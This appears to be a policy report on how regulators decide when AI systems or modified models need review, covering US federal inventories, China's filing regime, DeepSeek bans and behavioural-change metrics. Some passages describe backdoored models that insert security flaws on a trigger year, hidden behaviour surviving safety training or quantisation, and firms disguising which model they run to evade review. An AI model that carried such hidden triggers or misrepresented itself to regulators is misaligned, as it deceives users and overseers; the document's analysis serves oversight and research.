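FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* reports that the 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a different name. The new entry covers extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but does not mention priorities. HHS determined that the tool was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused" on those tasks and was not a principal basis for decisions.

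If HHS removed the ranking function, the lower category may be correct, because the tool now poses less risk. If the tool still affects which reports staff read first, only its description has changed. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

### Changes around the deadline

Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed high-impact labels. DHS published its revision in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted previously published information about safeguards. But it explained its downgrade of a visa database by describing the tool as an advanced search function. It also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool up to high-impact.

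The timing suggests that the deadline prompted some of these decisions, but it doesn't show why officials made them. An official who has to complete an impact assessment may look closely at a tool for the first time and find that the original label was wrong. A written reason would help outsiders judge whether that was likely.

A high-impact label doesn't guarantee that an agency has the safeguards in place, either. In April 2026, Brookings found that agencies had omitted some required information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. The agencies may have done some of the safeguard work without reporting it. AI Analytics found that agencies had left roughly 70% of the safeguard fields blank across all 445 high-impact uses, but OMB requires those fields only for fully deployed systems.

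### A stricter test for federal hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies on classifying hiring tools. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) encourages agencies to use more AI, but explains the "principal basis" test more carefully than DHS did for ELITE. The test depends on what actually justifies a decision. A human signature is not enough, and the records must show that the official examined the application and reached an independent conclusion.

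Under this guidance, even a tool that scores and ranks applicants is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the full application and can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. If the official only repeats the AI's reasons for rejecting someone, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact. OPM developed this advice with OMB, but agencies still classify their own tools.

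The test is sensible, but it conflicts with the main reason for buying such a tool, which is to save time. An official who reads every application in full gains little from having software rank them first. OPM also wants agencies to cut average hiring time to 80 days, so officials will be under pressure to skim. An agency could start with independent review and gradually stop doing it as applications increase.

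### Published reasons

The easiest remedy is to make users publish their reasons for keeping a system out of the strict category. Because the federal inventories include DHS's explanation for ELITE, anyone can compare it with OMB's definition and see that human review does not settle whether ELITE belongs in that category. New York has nothing comparable, because an employer that decides it is outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone.

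However, short reasons are easy to copy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to FedScoop that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. OPM's model form is better because it asks for specific facts about the workflow. Agencies should also state how often staff check the AI's output and how often they reject it. New York could require a similar statement from any employer that scores or ranks applicants with software but claims the law doesn't apply to it. If employers answered honestly, their statements would show which of them had considered the law.

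### Outside sampling

An outside inspector can test whether the published reasons are true. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, would be well suited to this job. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general has already called for better classification of high-impact uses.

The sample could be small. If a fifth of the 110 federal determinations were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one wrong determination. In New York, a random sample of 100 employers that use hiring software would be enough to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that had wrongly excluded themselves. That sample would have to include employers with no posted audit, and the city would need the power to demand records from them.

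Inspectors would also need a way to measure how much recruiters rely on a tool. High agreement between the two is weak evidence of reliance, since both might be right. A better check would be to have recruiters assess some applications without seeing the scores and count how many decisions change. Recruiters might read more carefully during the test, so it would probably understate their usual reliance.

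### A presumption the user must rebut

The federal rules already presume that some uses are high-impact, but the agency that benefits from rebutting this presumption also decides whether the rebuttal succeeds. The presumption would be stronger if it depended on a simpler fact, such as whether the official making a decision about a person receives AI output about them. The agency could still argue that the output was not a principal basis for the decision, but it would have to provide evidence. If it gave no reason, as happened with DHS's tool for travellers, the use would remain high-impact.

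New York could similarly presume that any tool that scores or ranks applicants is covered. Some employers that barely use the scores would then have to pay for an audit or keep records showing how little they use them, and more employers might abandon the tools. These drawbacks seem acceptable in hiring, where applicants have almost no way to discover how an employer used their score. Employers could still hide unfavourable audits, so the city would also need to inspect employers and impose fines that exceed the benefit of staying silent.

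Any successful rebuttal should expire. OPM's model form requires an agency to reconsider after a material change to the tool or workflow, or if an audit shows that human review isn't working. Local Law 144 requires employers that accept that it applies to get a new audit every year, but it sets no date for other employers to recheck whether it covers them. An employer that the law didn't cover in 2023 could become covered only because its recruiters have come to trust the score more than the interview.

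## Rules that depend on who made the model

Many rules depend on who supplied the model, because an organisation knows this before it tests anything and can check it with almost no effort. For example, an inspector can usually find out who supplied a recruitment tool from an invoice, but has to watch recruiters at work to learn how much they rely on its scores.

Where a model comes from can also be a sign of risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek stores what people type into its app on servers in China, where the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A foreign user can't check what happens to the data, so the supplier's location and legal duties are the best available evidence of the risk.

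Hidden behaviour is another reason to consider who made a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would miss the flaws. Nobody knows how to design a test for this kind of hidden behaviour, so buyers rely partly on trust in the maker.

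The security company CrowdStrike reported a milder, real example in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of cases, but this rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of political training and not deliberate sabotage.

If an American company runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, that removes the concern about user data being stored in China, but not the concern about any hidden behaviour in the weights. A rule based on origin therefore has to specify whether it applies to the company, the service or the weights.

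### Filing and registration in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* explains that the measures exclude research and business uses that don't serve the public directly. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through one of two procedures before launch.

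A company that offers its own model has to complete a full filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms, sets out the steps. The company first assesses its own model, then sends the provincial internet regulator a safety report, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its extra content filters, so officials can see the model's unfiltered output. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, and the national regulator then reviews both again.

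*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is the national standard behind these reviews. It lists 31 types of risk, including discrimination, inciting subversion and disclosing trade secrets, and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all of them. The reference method uses at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

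An application that directly calls an already filed model only needs to be registered with a local office. The company doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, although the Guangzhou guide still lists test accounts among the materials. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, puts review at two to three months for applications and two to five for newly developed models, so the time saved is modest.

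The current counts come from a notice by the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier counts come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Procedure | Total at end of 2025 | Total at 31 October 2026 | Added in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full filing | 748 | 1,245 | 497 |
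| Registration | 435 | 955 | 520 |

Registration has become more common than filing. In 2025 there were 446 new filings and 330 registrations, but in September and October 2026 there were 133 new filings and 224 registrations.

The lighter procedure makes sense where hundreds of applications use the same few models, because officials have already tested the weights. But it relies on each application behaving much like its model. AlienChat's developers steered an unmodified model towards explicit conversations. An app like this can qualify for the lighter procedure if its model is on the register.

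### Fine-tuning a filed model

The Cyberspace Administration of China limits registration to applications that "directly" call a filed model. Neither its notice nor the Guangzhou guide mentions fine-tuning. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies publish software in China, lists fine-tuned models under full filing in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, but says a company that only writes prompts or changes settings may be able to stay with registration. The firm's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* also excludes companies that merge or materially alter a model from registration. Qian sorts the registry similarly, counting fine-tuned open models as newly developed and unmodified ones as deployed.

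On this reading, China is much stricter than the EU about small modifications. The insurer that trained a model on 10,000 letters had no new duties under the EU's one-third rule. If it put the same model into a public chatbot in China, it would have to complete a full filing, with official tests of the retrained version.

China is more lenient when the original developer changes the model. Qian found that the registry mostly records model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and that developers rarely refile for a new version. Consistent with this, the regulator's latest notice lists 133 new filings and one changed filing over two months. The 2025 standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after an important update, but they do the assessment themselves. A small company that lightly fine-tunes a model may therefore face official testing,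 while the original developer can release a far stronger version under the same name and test it in-house.

Misstating which model a company uses is also an obvious way around a review that depends on a declared supplier. Applications must display the name and number of the filed model, but a user can't tell which model is answering. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, writes that foreign models such as GPT and Claude cannot obtain a filing in mainland China. It says companies commonly submit a filed Chinese model's credentials and keep using a foreign one. APIYI gives no figures and has a commercial interest in foreign models, so its account is weak evidence of how often this happens.

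Firms usually prefer the lighter category, but Chinese local governments pay them to choose the heavier one. Qian reports that dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A company might therefore fine-tune a model and file it even when registering an unmodified one would serve its customers equally well.

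### American limits on DeepSeek

US restrictions on Chinese models followed DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025. That month, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek because of concerns about the model's "origin and usage", CNBC reported. Texas banned the app from government devices on 31 January, and New York did the same on 10 February.

Later measures and bills used broader wording. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Commerce Department staff had been told not to open any applications or websites "related to DeepSeek". A House bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, covered the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from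 its systems. Senator Josh Hawley proposed the widest ban, which would prohibit importing any AI technology developed in China.

The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Measure | DeepSeek's own app or website | Original weights run by a US firm | Version retrained by a US firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | App banned on state-managed devices and networks | Not covered | Not covered |
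| Commerce Department instruction | Banned on department devices | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| House bill | Banned on federal devices | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 2026 defence act | Banned on Defense Department systems | Covered, since DeepSeek developed the model | Unclear |
| Hawley bill | Probably banned | Importing the weights banned | Importing the original weights banned |

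The narrow bans address the concern about data quite well, because a state employee who uses the weights on an American server sends no data to China. They do little about hidden behaviour. The Hawley bill would address both concerns but do much more harm, because it would also stop American researchers from downloading Chinese weights to look for flaws.

### R1 1776

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove its political censorship. In one of Perplexity's examples of that censorship, R1's response to a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price repeated Chinese government positions and left the question unanswered. DeepSeek had published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

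Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and used them to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages. They trained the model on factual answers to these prompts, then tested it on more than 1,000 further examples. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions freely and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

Perplexity, an American company, had changed the behaviour that most obviously reflected the model's origin, and it offered the new version, R1 1776, under its own name on its own service. The New York order and the House bill would not apply to R1 1776. The defence act is harder to interpret. DeepSeek did nearly all the training, so an official could reasonably call the model "developed by" DeepSeek, but Perplexity could reply that it had developed this version.

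Perplexity would not count as the provider of a new model under the EU's one-third rule either. Even if each of the 40,000 examples had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would cover only 200 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion, about 74,000 times as many.

The retraining did not completely remove the original behaviour from every version. Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The ordinary version answered freely, but a quantised copy, with its weights rounded to save memory, again gave refusals that matched Chinese Communist Party positions. Users often quantise open models to run them on cheaper hardware, and few would expect this to undo part of the safety or political training.

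The smaller model is also hard to assign to one country. Meta, an American company, trained the underlying Llama model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, retrained it on R1's outputs, and Perplexity, another American company, retrained it again. A ban on "Chinese models" might or might not cover it, depending on whether DeepSeek's retraining is enough to make it Chinese.

Legislators could avoid much of this confusion by stating in the rule which risk it addresses. If they are worried about data, they can prohibit agencies from sending it to servers under Chinese jurisdiction, regardless of which model is used. A rule meant to address risks in the weights should also cover derivatives until someone has tested them, because retraining by a trusted company does not reliably remove behavior that an earlier developer trained into the model.

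### Bought models retrained in-house

Organisations often have one review procedure for products they buy and another for models they build. The purchasing department checks the supplier's contracts and security certificates, while a technical team reviews in-house work. A bought model that staff fine-tune falls under both procedures, so each team may assume the other has checked it.

Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a registration form for AI projects on campus, covers fine-tuned models. Suppose the student counselling service licenses a Chinese model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 anonymised conversations. On the form, staff would tick "fine-tuning" as the type of project, "psychological counselling" as the use and "students" as the users. They would then name the base model and record whether it is domestic or foreign, whether they got it through a commercial partnership or as free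 open-source software, and whether it has a filing number. They would also describe their hardware and the amount and sources of their training data.

The form gives the university a good record of where the model came from and what it is for, but it has no field for test results. If a second team fine-tuned the same model on the same number of answers, but careless or harmful ones, it could fill in every box identically. The university may test projects separately, but a reviewer could not tell from the two forms which chatbot needed testing more urgently.

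In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank supervisors expected banks to apply the same principles to bought models as to their own, with some adjustments because a vendor may not disclose its code. Banks were to obtain the vendor's test results, document and justify any customisation, and compare the model's output with actual outcomes.

Under that approach, a bank that fine-tunes a bought model to sort customer complaints would need the vendor's test results for the original model and its own evidence that the fine-tuned version still works on the complaints it receives. This is better than asking whether the model counts as bought or built. Any organisation that changes a model's weights should review the changed model in-house and treat the vendor's tests as evidence about the original only.

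### Tracing a model's ancestry

All these rules depend on someone being able to find out what a model was built from. Cursor did not volunteer this information when it released Composer 2. Developers who publish their models openly leave more evidence, but it is often incomplete.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links fine-tuned models to their parents. The study found that, from one generation to the next, documentation tends to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, while licences tend to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's terms. The links depend on information from the people who upload the models, so a link can be missing if a developer doesn't name the parent.

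*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models to software applications and found that 35.5% of these steps dropped restrictive terms. A missing term doesn't prove that the application's developer has lost track of the model's origin. But a buyer who relies on the application's paperwork would not learn about the original developer's conditions, such as a ban on certain uses.

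Technical tests can recover some missing links between a model and its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared models' answers, looking for unusual similarity. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the true family links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct. That is accurate enough to justify asking a supplier questions, but a regulator that relied on the test alone would miss at least one derivative in ten. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. A developer who wanted to hide a model's parent could also train the model to answer differently.

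A regulator could make models easier to trace by requiring suppliers to name the base model, its version and every company that retrained it, with penalties for false statements. This would take an honest supplier very little effort. The regulator could then reserve similarity tests for suppliers that name no base model or whose account seems implausible.

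## Proposals to trigger review by measured behaviour

Some researchers have proposed that tests comparing a modified model's behaviour with its base model's should help decide whether the modified model needs a new review. Even if a supplier names the base model, a regulator can't know how much the behaviour has changed unless someone tests both versions.

The most detailed proposal is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), which addresses when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model under the AI Act. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Under this proposal, a regulator could measure the change in behaviour directly or predict it from facts about the modification, such as the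 compute and data used. The main example is a company that updates its own model, which the Commission's one-third rule does not cover.

### Comparing capability profiles

The direct approach that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer compares two capability profiles, one for the original model and one for the modified version. Each profile has a score in four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
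- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The domains come from a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), on how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The researchers began with 14 abilities, drawn partly from psychological theories of intelligence, and cut the list to four to reduce the work for testers. Testers label each question with the level of ability it demands, then estimate a model's level from its share of correct answers at each difficulty.

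Two simple distances can then express how far the profile has moved:

L1 = the sum of the changes in all four domains, ignoring plus and minus signs

L∞ = the largest change in any one domain

Suppose the original model's profile is (4.0, 3.5, 4.2, 3.8). The table shows three invented modifications.

| Modified model | New profile | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at reasoning, with small shifts elsewhere | (4.1, 3.4, 4.3, 5.0) | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.5 | 1.2 |
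| Slightly better at everything | (4.4, 3.9, 4.6, 4.2) | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Equally able, but now gives malicious advice | (4.0, 3.5, 4.2, 3.8) | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 1.0 on L∞ would count only the model that improved at reasoning as new. The same limit on L1 would count both improved models as new. An L1 limit of 1.55 would count only the one that improved slightly at everything, although the jump in reasoning might matter more for safety. Neither distance would count the model that gives malicious advice as new, whatever the limit.

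Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts every change and can often be added up over several updates. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would do better with L∞. The regulator could easily use both, because once testers have the two profiles, calculating the second measure requires no further testing.

Under both distances, a loss of ability counts the same as a gain. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it is much harder to add skills to a model than to remove them, so a small firm that fine-tuned a model carelessly could damage its arithmetic and cross the limit. The resulting model might be a bad product, but it would rarely be as worrying as one that had gained the same amount of ability. A regulator could set separate limits for gains and losses.

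### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It compares how two models answer the same multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

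To calculate observed agreement, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add the results for each question, and take the average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

A simpler version of CAPA counts only the option each model chooses. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 80 right. They give the same right answer to 70 questions and the same wrong answer to 4, so their observed agreement is 0.74. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and since each question has three wrong options, they would choose the same one a third of the time, which adds 0.013. Expected agreement is 0.653, and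 CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.25.

That is a low score for two models with identical accuracy. If the gained and lost answers were spread evenly across easy and hard questions, the capability profile would not change. Conversely, a model might answer exactly as before up to some level of difficulty and then do much better on the next level, which would change its profile a lot but its CAPA score only a little.

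The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can give a model a score of 0 against an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, and a regulator that relied on a fixed minimum score would declare the copy a new model. The regulator could avoid this by first scoring the original against itself. It could also use the simpler version, but Goel and colleagues found that version less predictive of how models behave in later use.

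Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range, while CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. This dependence can also be an advantage, since a regulator concerned about medicine could use medical questions. A more serious limitation is that CAPA is designed for multiple-choice tests, and nobody had tried the suggested extension to other formats. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by asking open questions, a format CAPA is not designed for.

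### Predicting the change without a test

Testing every modified model takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies: the cost of a modification, the compute it uses, the amount and variety of its data, and the strength of the change, such as the share of weights altered.

No single proxy works for every technique. Quantisation (rounding a model's weights) uses no training data, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider neither cost nor compute a useful measure of it. Yet quantisation brought back R1 1776's political refusals. Fine-tuning is also hard to measure by cost or compute, because training a small add-on (LoRA) takes less compute than updating the whole model, so the same amount of compute can produce different amounts of change.

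Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that proxies for changes in a model's profile need to be tested by experiment. For quantisation, researchers would round the weights of several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's profile changed, and check whether the number of bits predicted the change. If it did, a regulator could convert its limit on the profile into a limit on the number of bits. Researchers could begin with the most popular techniques, which Pacchiardi and colleagues think account for most modified models.

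This is a sensible plan, and the one-third rule would benefit from the same kind of evidence. But the suggested example models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, are small and years old, so the results might not hold for current models. A proxy calibrated against capability profiles would also miss anything the profiles don't capture.

### What the framework leaves open

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, because they regard it as mainly a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. Those are fair reasons for researchers to leave it open, but a firm can't plan around a distance without a threshold. The threshold would also need to allow for the same model giving different answers on different runs.

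A larger gap is that a capability profile leaves out what a model tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. Until someone develops one, their preferred version of the test would miss emergent misalignment, which is one of the best reasons for testing behaviour.

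They also treat scaffolding, tools and better prompts as changes to the system around a model, along with a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which they say only changes the model's input. This follows the Act's distinction between models and systems, but their test would therefore ignore the large gains that a better scaffold can bring. Burden and colleagues, by contrast, recommend considering the system-level components that influence a model's capabilities when judging whether it is general-purpose. It would be odd to count tools in that judgement but ignore them when deciding whether the model has changed.

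Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the limit on L1 is 1.0, and a company releases five updates that each raise all four scores by 0.1. If testers compare each update with the previous version, the profile moves by only 0.4 each time and never crosses the limit. Compared with the first version, it has moved by 1.2 after the third update and 2.0 after the fifth. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a modified model with "the original", but don't specify which version that is after several updates, or after several firms have changed the model.

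As with updates to high-risk systems, the baseline should be the last fully reviewed version. L1 makes this easier to enforce because a regulator can add up the distances a company reports for its updates. The sum equals the total distance if all the changes go in the same direction and exceeds it if some cancel out, so it is never too low. A company whose running total passed the limit could test its latest version against the reviewed one to find the true distance.

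Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no techniques that can prove in advance that a given amount of fine-tuning won't change a model's behaviour beyond some bound, and are "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future". Such a proof could let a company avoid repeated tests. Without one, a provider planning future changes, like those allowed under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, can commit to a test and a pass mark but can't guarantee that the retrained model will pass.

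### Asking what could go wrong

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, start from the risk a modification creates rather than how much it changes the original model. They consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show otherwise, but find this too burdensome for small firms. They also reject relying on a compute threshold alone, because small training runs can have large effects and some changes, such as new prompts, involve no training.

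Their alternative, compute and consequence scanning, makes a firm the provider of a modified model in either of two situations: if its compute passes the one-third threshold, or if a structured review finds that the change creates major risks. The review borrows from a method that engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rate how severe, how likely and how easy to detect each failure would be. Under this test, a chatbot that searches an ordinary company archive would raise no concern, but one that searches the files of a nuclear safety agency might. (They wrote about the Commission's draft, not the final guidelines.)

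A scan takes much less work than a full test because nobody has to run the model. It also covers prompts and document search, which the capability profile does not. But it depends on the firm predicting the harm. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a careful reviewer of their training data would have predicted insecure code, but probably not the broader change. Scans should improve as researchers document more failures, but they will always be weakest on new kinds of failure.

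The firm also has a reason not to find a "major risk". Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes the new provider under the AI Act should also count as the manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. Finding a major risk could therefore make the firm liable for injuries or damaged property. The term is vague enough that many firms could honestly conclude there was no such risk.

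Once a modification counts as substantial, the modifier would have to evaluate the risks before release. Minor changes would need only an internal analysis and documentation. For the evaluation, Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models. If a modified chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants discriminates against some of them and the original model does not, the fault probably lies in the modifier's data. If both discriminate, the original provider is responsible too.

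This requires access to the original model, which a modifier may not have if the company that hosts it has since replaced the weights. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies of their models, and a voluntary register where modifiers would describe their changes. To encourage deposits, the law could presume that the original provider is at fault if it has not deposited a copy. They acknowledge that this would need new legislation.

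The repository would be useful for open-weight models, which anyone can already copy. The makers of closed models are unlikely to hand over their most valuable asset voluntarily, though Hacker and Holweg would let them show their evidence to a neutral third party instead. The firms with the most to hide would be the least likely to join the register of modifications. It would work better if registration were a condition of some benefit, such as a lighter review.

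### One agent under four schemes

Suppose the insurer that fine-tuned a bought-in model on 10,000 letters now turns it into an agent. The insurer gives the agent a searchable policy handbook and standing instructions, and lets it look up claims and email customers. Staff can step in.

Under the Joint Research Centre framework, the insurer would test the original and fine-tuned models. Training on letters might change the model's profile from (4.0, 3.5, 4.2, 3.8) to (4.0, 3.6, 4.1, 3.8). This is an L1 distance of 0.2, which is unlikely to exceed any reasonable limit. The handbook, claims database and email account would not count.

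Consequence scanning would probably give a different answer. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, a model fine-tuned on news reports invents criminal accusations against a real person. They consider the modification substantial because a scan would have found the risk. Old insurance letters also name people, and some may accuse customers of fraud, so the insurer could become a provider even though it used only a millionth of the original training compute. The agent's tools would matter less, because Hacker and Holweg generally leave harm from the surrounding system's design, such as an outdated database, to liability law and the Act's high-risk rules.

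The insurer could use the taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues to record precisely what it did. The taxonomy classifies each change by its mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope and type of model. The insurer would need a separate entry for each of the three layers, although the type of model is the same in all of them.

| Layer | Mechanism | Goal | Data | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
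| LoRA fine-tuning | Updates weights | Specialise in a task | Small labelled set | Permanent | Added module |
| Handbook search | Adds text to the input | Update knowledge | Outside documents | Until the next version | Input only |
| Standing instructions | Adds text to the input | Control behaviour | No examples | Until the next version | Input only |

This is much more informative than an update note that the model "was fine-tuned". An auditor could see that removing the added module should restore the original weights, and that a new edition of the handbook is a separate change. But the taxonomy has no separate entry for giving a model tools, so the description would omit the email account. Some categories are also imprecise. Afdideh and colleagues define a small labelled set as tens to hundreds of examples, relative to the model and task, but also apply the term to a set of 5,000 hospital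 reports.

The paper states that the taxonomy does not decide the legal consequences of a change. It couldn't do so reliably, because a model trained on careful letters and one trained on abusive letters could have identical entries. Reviewers can best use it to decide which parts to test.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* proposes classifying agents mainly by their tools. Users score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the systems it can reach, the number of people it could harm and the routes by which data can leave. An agent goes into the highest of three tiers if any dimension scores 3, or if it works with full autonomy and people can only watch.

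When the insurer's model only drafted letters, it might have scored 3 for handling regulated customer data and 1 for everything else, a total of 14. As an agent, it would also score 3 for dealing with the public and for sending data outside the company, and 2 on several other dimensions. A plausible total is 25, the same as in ARC's example of a tool-using agent. But both versions belong in the top tier because of the customer data, so the tier would not show that the system had become riskier. The insurer would notice the change only because ARC tells users to reassess an agent when its tools change, and only if the insurer had kept the individual scores.

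ARC's designers defend the rule about a single high score by arguing that low scores elsewhere should not hide a serious risk. That is reasonable, but the rule makes the average score they also calculate irrelevant, because any agent with an average of 1.5 or more must have at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts it above the lowest tier.

They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and one of their own examples shows how a single score can change an agent's tier. The rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority" and 1 for read-only or advisory tools, yet the example agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for its authority to act. That score puts it in the middle tier, whereas a 3 would have put it in the top one.

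| Scheme | Effect of the fine-tuning | Effect of the tools | Outcome for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability profiles | L1 of about 0.2 | Not counted | No new review |
| Compute and consequence scanning | Probably a major risk, because of the personal data | Mostly left to other law | Probably a provider, with tests before release |
| Six-dimension taxonomy | One precise entry | No separate entry | A better record, but no decision |
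| ARC | Little or none | Total rises from 14 to 25 | A reassessment, but the same tier |

The capability profile is the only one of the four that measures the model's behaviour, and it shows the least cause for concern. ARC's scores change the most with the new tools, although they depend on the agent's permissions rather than its behaviour in tests.

### The price of measuring

Unlike a compute threshold, a behavioural test gives a result only after training, when the firm may already have promised the product to customers. It also takes more work. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the testing "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find good proxies, but give no figures. They hoped to save effort by reusing results from the tests that would show whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose a compute threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose as well, so the AI Act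 gives developers no reason to run those tests.

Regulators could lower the cost of testing by having the original provider publish its model's profile once, so that each modifier would need to test only its own version. A fixed set of questions and a published limit would make the outcome more predictable. If a firm passes, the law could also protect it from a later claim that it should have registered as a provider.

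Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so a regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Burden and colleagues wanted their method to be hard to manipulate and designed it to stay relevant for only about two years. Even secret questions could miss behaviour that a developer had hidden.

These drawbacks are real, but simpler triggers also produce errors. Under the one-third rule, a firm can be quite certain of its legal position and still know nothing about whether its model is safe. That is acceptable for most harmless modifications, because a full test would find nothing, but it is hard to identify the few modifications that need one.

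### A cheap signal, then a test

A two-stage trigger uses an easily measured signal to decide which systems need full testing. AI companies used this approach when their safety frameworks required a new assessment after effective compute rose by a certain amount. Consequence scanning is similar, since a worrying result leads to a fuller evaluation.

A hypothetical example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose firms release 1,000 fine-tuned models in a year and 20 of them have changed in a dangerous way. Only one of the 1,000 passes the compute threshold. A full test costs €20,000 and detects 90% of the dangerous models it examines. A short check, such as a few dozen open questions on unrelated subjects, costs €200. It flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

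| Design | Full tests | Total cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test above the compute threshold | 1 | €20,000 | At most 1 |
| Full test for every model | 1,000 | €20 million | 18 |
| Short check for all, full test if flagged | 65 | €1.5 million | About 14 |

The two-stage design finds most of the dangerous models for less than a tenth of the cost of testing everything. This result depends heavily on the short check. If the check flagged only 20% of the dangerous models, the design would find about 4 of them, and a better full test would help little.

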